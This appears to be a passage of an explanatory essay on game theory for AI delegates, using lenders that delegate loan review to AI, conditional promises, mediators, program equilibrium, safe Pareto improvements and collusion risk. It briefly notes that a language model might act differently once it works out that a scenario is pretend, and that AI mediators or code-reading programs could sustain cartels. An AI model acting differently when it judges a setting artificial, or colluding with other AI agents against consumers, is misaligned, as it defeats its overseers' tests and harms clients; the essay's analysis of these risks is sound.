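The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Even inspectors would have struggled to detect the programme, because laboratories that make weapons look much like laboratories that make vaccines.

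Delegation is more like the second case. From outside, a loan officer who reads each file looks the same as one who approves everything, and a drone that waits for human confirmation looks the same as one that does not. An operator could also switch the drone from one mode to the other with a software update.

### Promises that depend on other promises

A promise of the form "I will keep my reviewers if you keep yours" removes the main danger in a stag hunt, which is being the only careful lender. In the version with h = 6, where one careless lender is enough to cause all the damage, the only careful lender would get −9. If both lenders keep their promises, each gets 0. Either would get −1 by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs no penalty. The same is true of states in the game that Roussel and colleagues call "Trust".

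Talk alone may not create that expectation. A lender that secretly planned to delegate would make the same promise, because it would do better if its rival kept its reviewers (−1) than if it did not (−4). The lenders still need some evidence that both have begun to comply.

In a prisoner's dilemma the promise needs more support, because a lender that breaks it gains 3. The lenders must either expect to meet again or stand to lose more than 3 by breaking the promise. Hassabis and Amodei voiced conditional support for a pause in January 2026, but their statements had no such backing, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get. In September he called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, but none of these statements binds anyone yet.

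Binding promises can also hold a larger group together. Of the ten lenders with h = 4, at least eight had to keep their reviewers for the group to gain, and any of the eight could gain 4.6 by leaving. Suppose each lender that signs binds itself to keep its reviewers as long as at least seven others do. If exactly eight sign, a lender that withdraws releases the other seven from their promises, all ten delegate, and it loses 0.5, so the eight stay. Each lender would still rather be one of the two outsiders, so it may wait for others to sign first. A threshold of ten would leave no outsiders but, like the windfall clause, would fail if a single lender refused.

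### Sanctions and rewards from rivals

Rivals can impose the missing penalty themselves. For example, a careful lender might refuse to share fraud data with a lender that has dropped its reviewers. If the cheat lost more than 3 as a result, it would be better off keeping its reviewers. But the careful lender would probably lose something by refusing too, and with ten lenders, each would prefer that another do it.

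*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, by Han and colleagues, studies sanctions and rewards in a race to develop AI. A team can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. Sanctions can reduce unsafe development, but they can do harm when the risk is low. Rewards avoid that harm in several of the scenarios because they make safe teams faster.

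Han, Lenaerts and colleagues propose another way to avoid excessive punishment in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Teams choose whether to pledge to act safely, and only those that break their pledge face sanctions, from peers or an institution. In their model, this leads to good outcomes across the short races they consider. The model still assumes that somebody can see who broke the pledge.

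### Letting the delegates make the deal

AI delegates could carry out conditional promises directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable party that offers to play on behalf of anyone who asks but cannot force anyone to use it. Suppose a mediator keeps the reviewers at both lenders if both sign up, and delegates on behalf of a lender that signs up alone. With the payoffs of the original dilemma, a lender gets:

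| Lender's choice | Rival uses the mediator | Rival delegates on its own | Rival retains on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the mediator** | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| **Delegates on its own** | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| **Retains on its own** | −5 | −5 | 0 |

Using the mediator is never worse than delegating alone, and it is better if the rival uses it too. With more players it can be risky, because punishing those who stay out may also hurt the clients. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that acts only in ways that leave all its clients better off than if none had used it.

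In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) replaces the mediator with programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits one. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", they cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If one lender submitted any other program, its rival would defect by delegating, and the first lender would get −2 at best. Tennenholtz proves that similar programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

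Identical code is a fragile basis for an agreement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would end the cooperation. Programs can cooperate despite such differences if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. But it is much harder to prove anything about a bank's language model than about a few lines of code, and the bank would also have to reveal its prompt and show that it could not change the prompt afterwards.

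### Making disagreement less costly

All these devices require the players to agree on what to aim for. That is easy in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player knows that both would otherwise defect. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that in Chicken, each player may expect the other to give way, so no single compromise looks like an improvement to both.

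A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every player does at least as well as before, however the delegates would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a representative, who can either demand the desert or refrain. Both representatives will raise armies whatever they choose, because an unarmed country risks invasion. If both demand the desert, the countries go to war.

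The countries can instead tell their representatives to raise no armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face a game with exactly the same structure as before and should play it the same way, although a clash would have different real consequences.

| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
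|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this payoff to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds to see that the new instructions benefit them.

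Each country's instructions must apply only if the other gives matching ones, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. The argument also assumes that representatives respond to a pretend war just as they would to a real one. A human might respond differently, and so might a language model that had worked out that the war was pretend.

Verifying such instructions in advance may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards, including promises to give up certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add side payments. In one of their games, a player who gives way gets 1 while the other gets 5. Under their scheme, the player who gives way makes a larger concession, is paid for it, and ends up with 3. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common.

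### Collusion with the same tools

A mediator that gets both lenders to keep their reviewers could just as easily get both to keep interest rates high. Undercutting a rival can have the same payoffs for the lenders as dropping reviewers, so the mediator has no way to distinguish a useful agreement from a cartel. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux et al., 2026) finds that programs cooperate more when they have more information about each other, including where that cooperation is unwanted.

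Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg ask when even an intermediary that can punish defectors cannot arrange collusion. In the simplest case, there is an outcome whose payoff each player can guarantee by its own action, and every other outcome has a lower total. Any other deal would then give someone less than they could guarantee themselves. The lenders' dilemma does not meet this condition, because each lender can guarantee itself only −2 while mutual review gives both 0, so a mediator can help them. A price war between them would fail the condition for the same reason.

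Regulators can use the result to block collusion by making departures from competition costly enough in total. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg find that this often takes much smaller fines than making competition a dominant strategy. But if such fines applied to every joint decision, they would also stop the lenders from agreeing to review their loans. A regulator could let a mediator decide how lenders check applications but bar the mediator from setting interest rates. The regulator would still have to monitor the number of loans, because lenders that agree to be stricter will also lend less, and scarcer credit can push up rates without anyone agreeing on a price.
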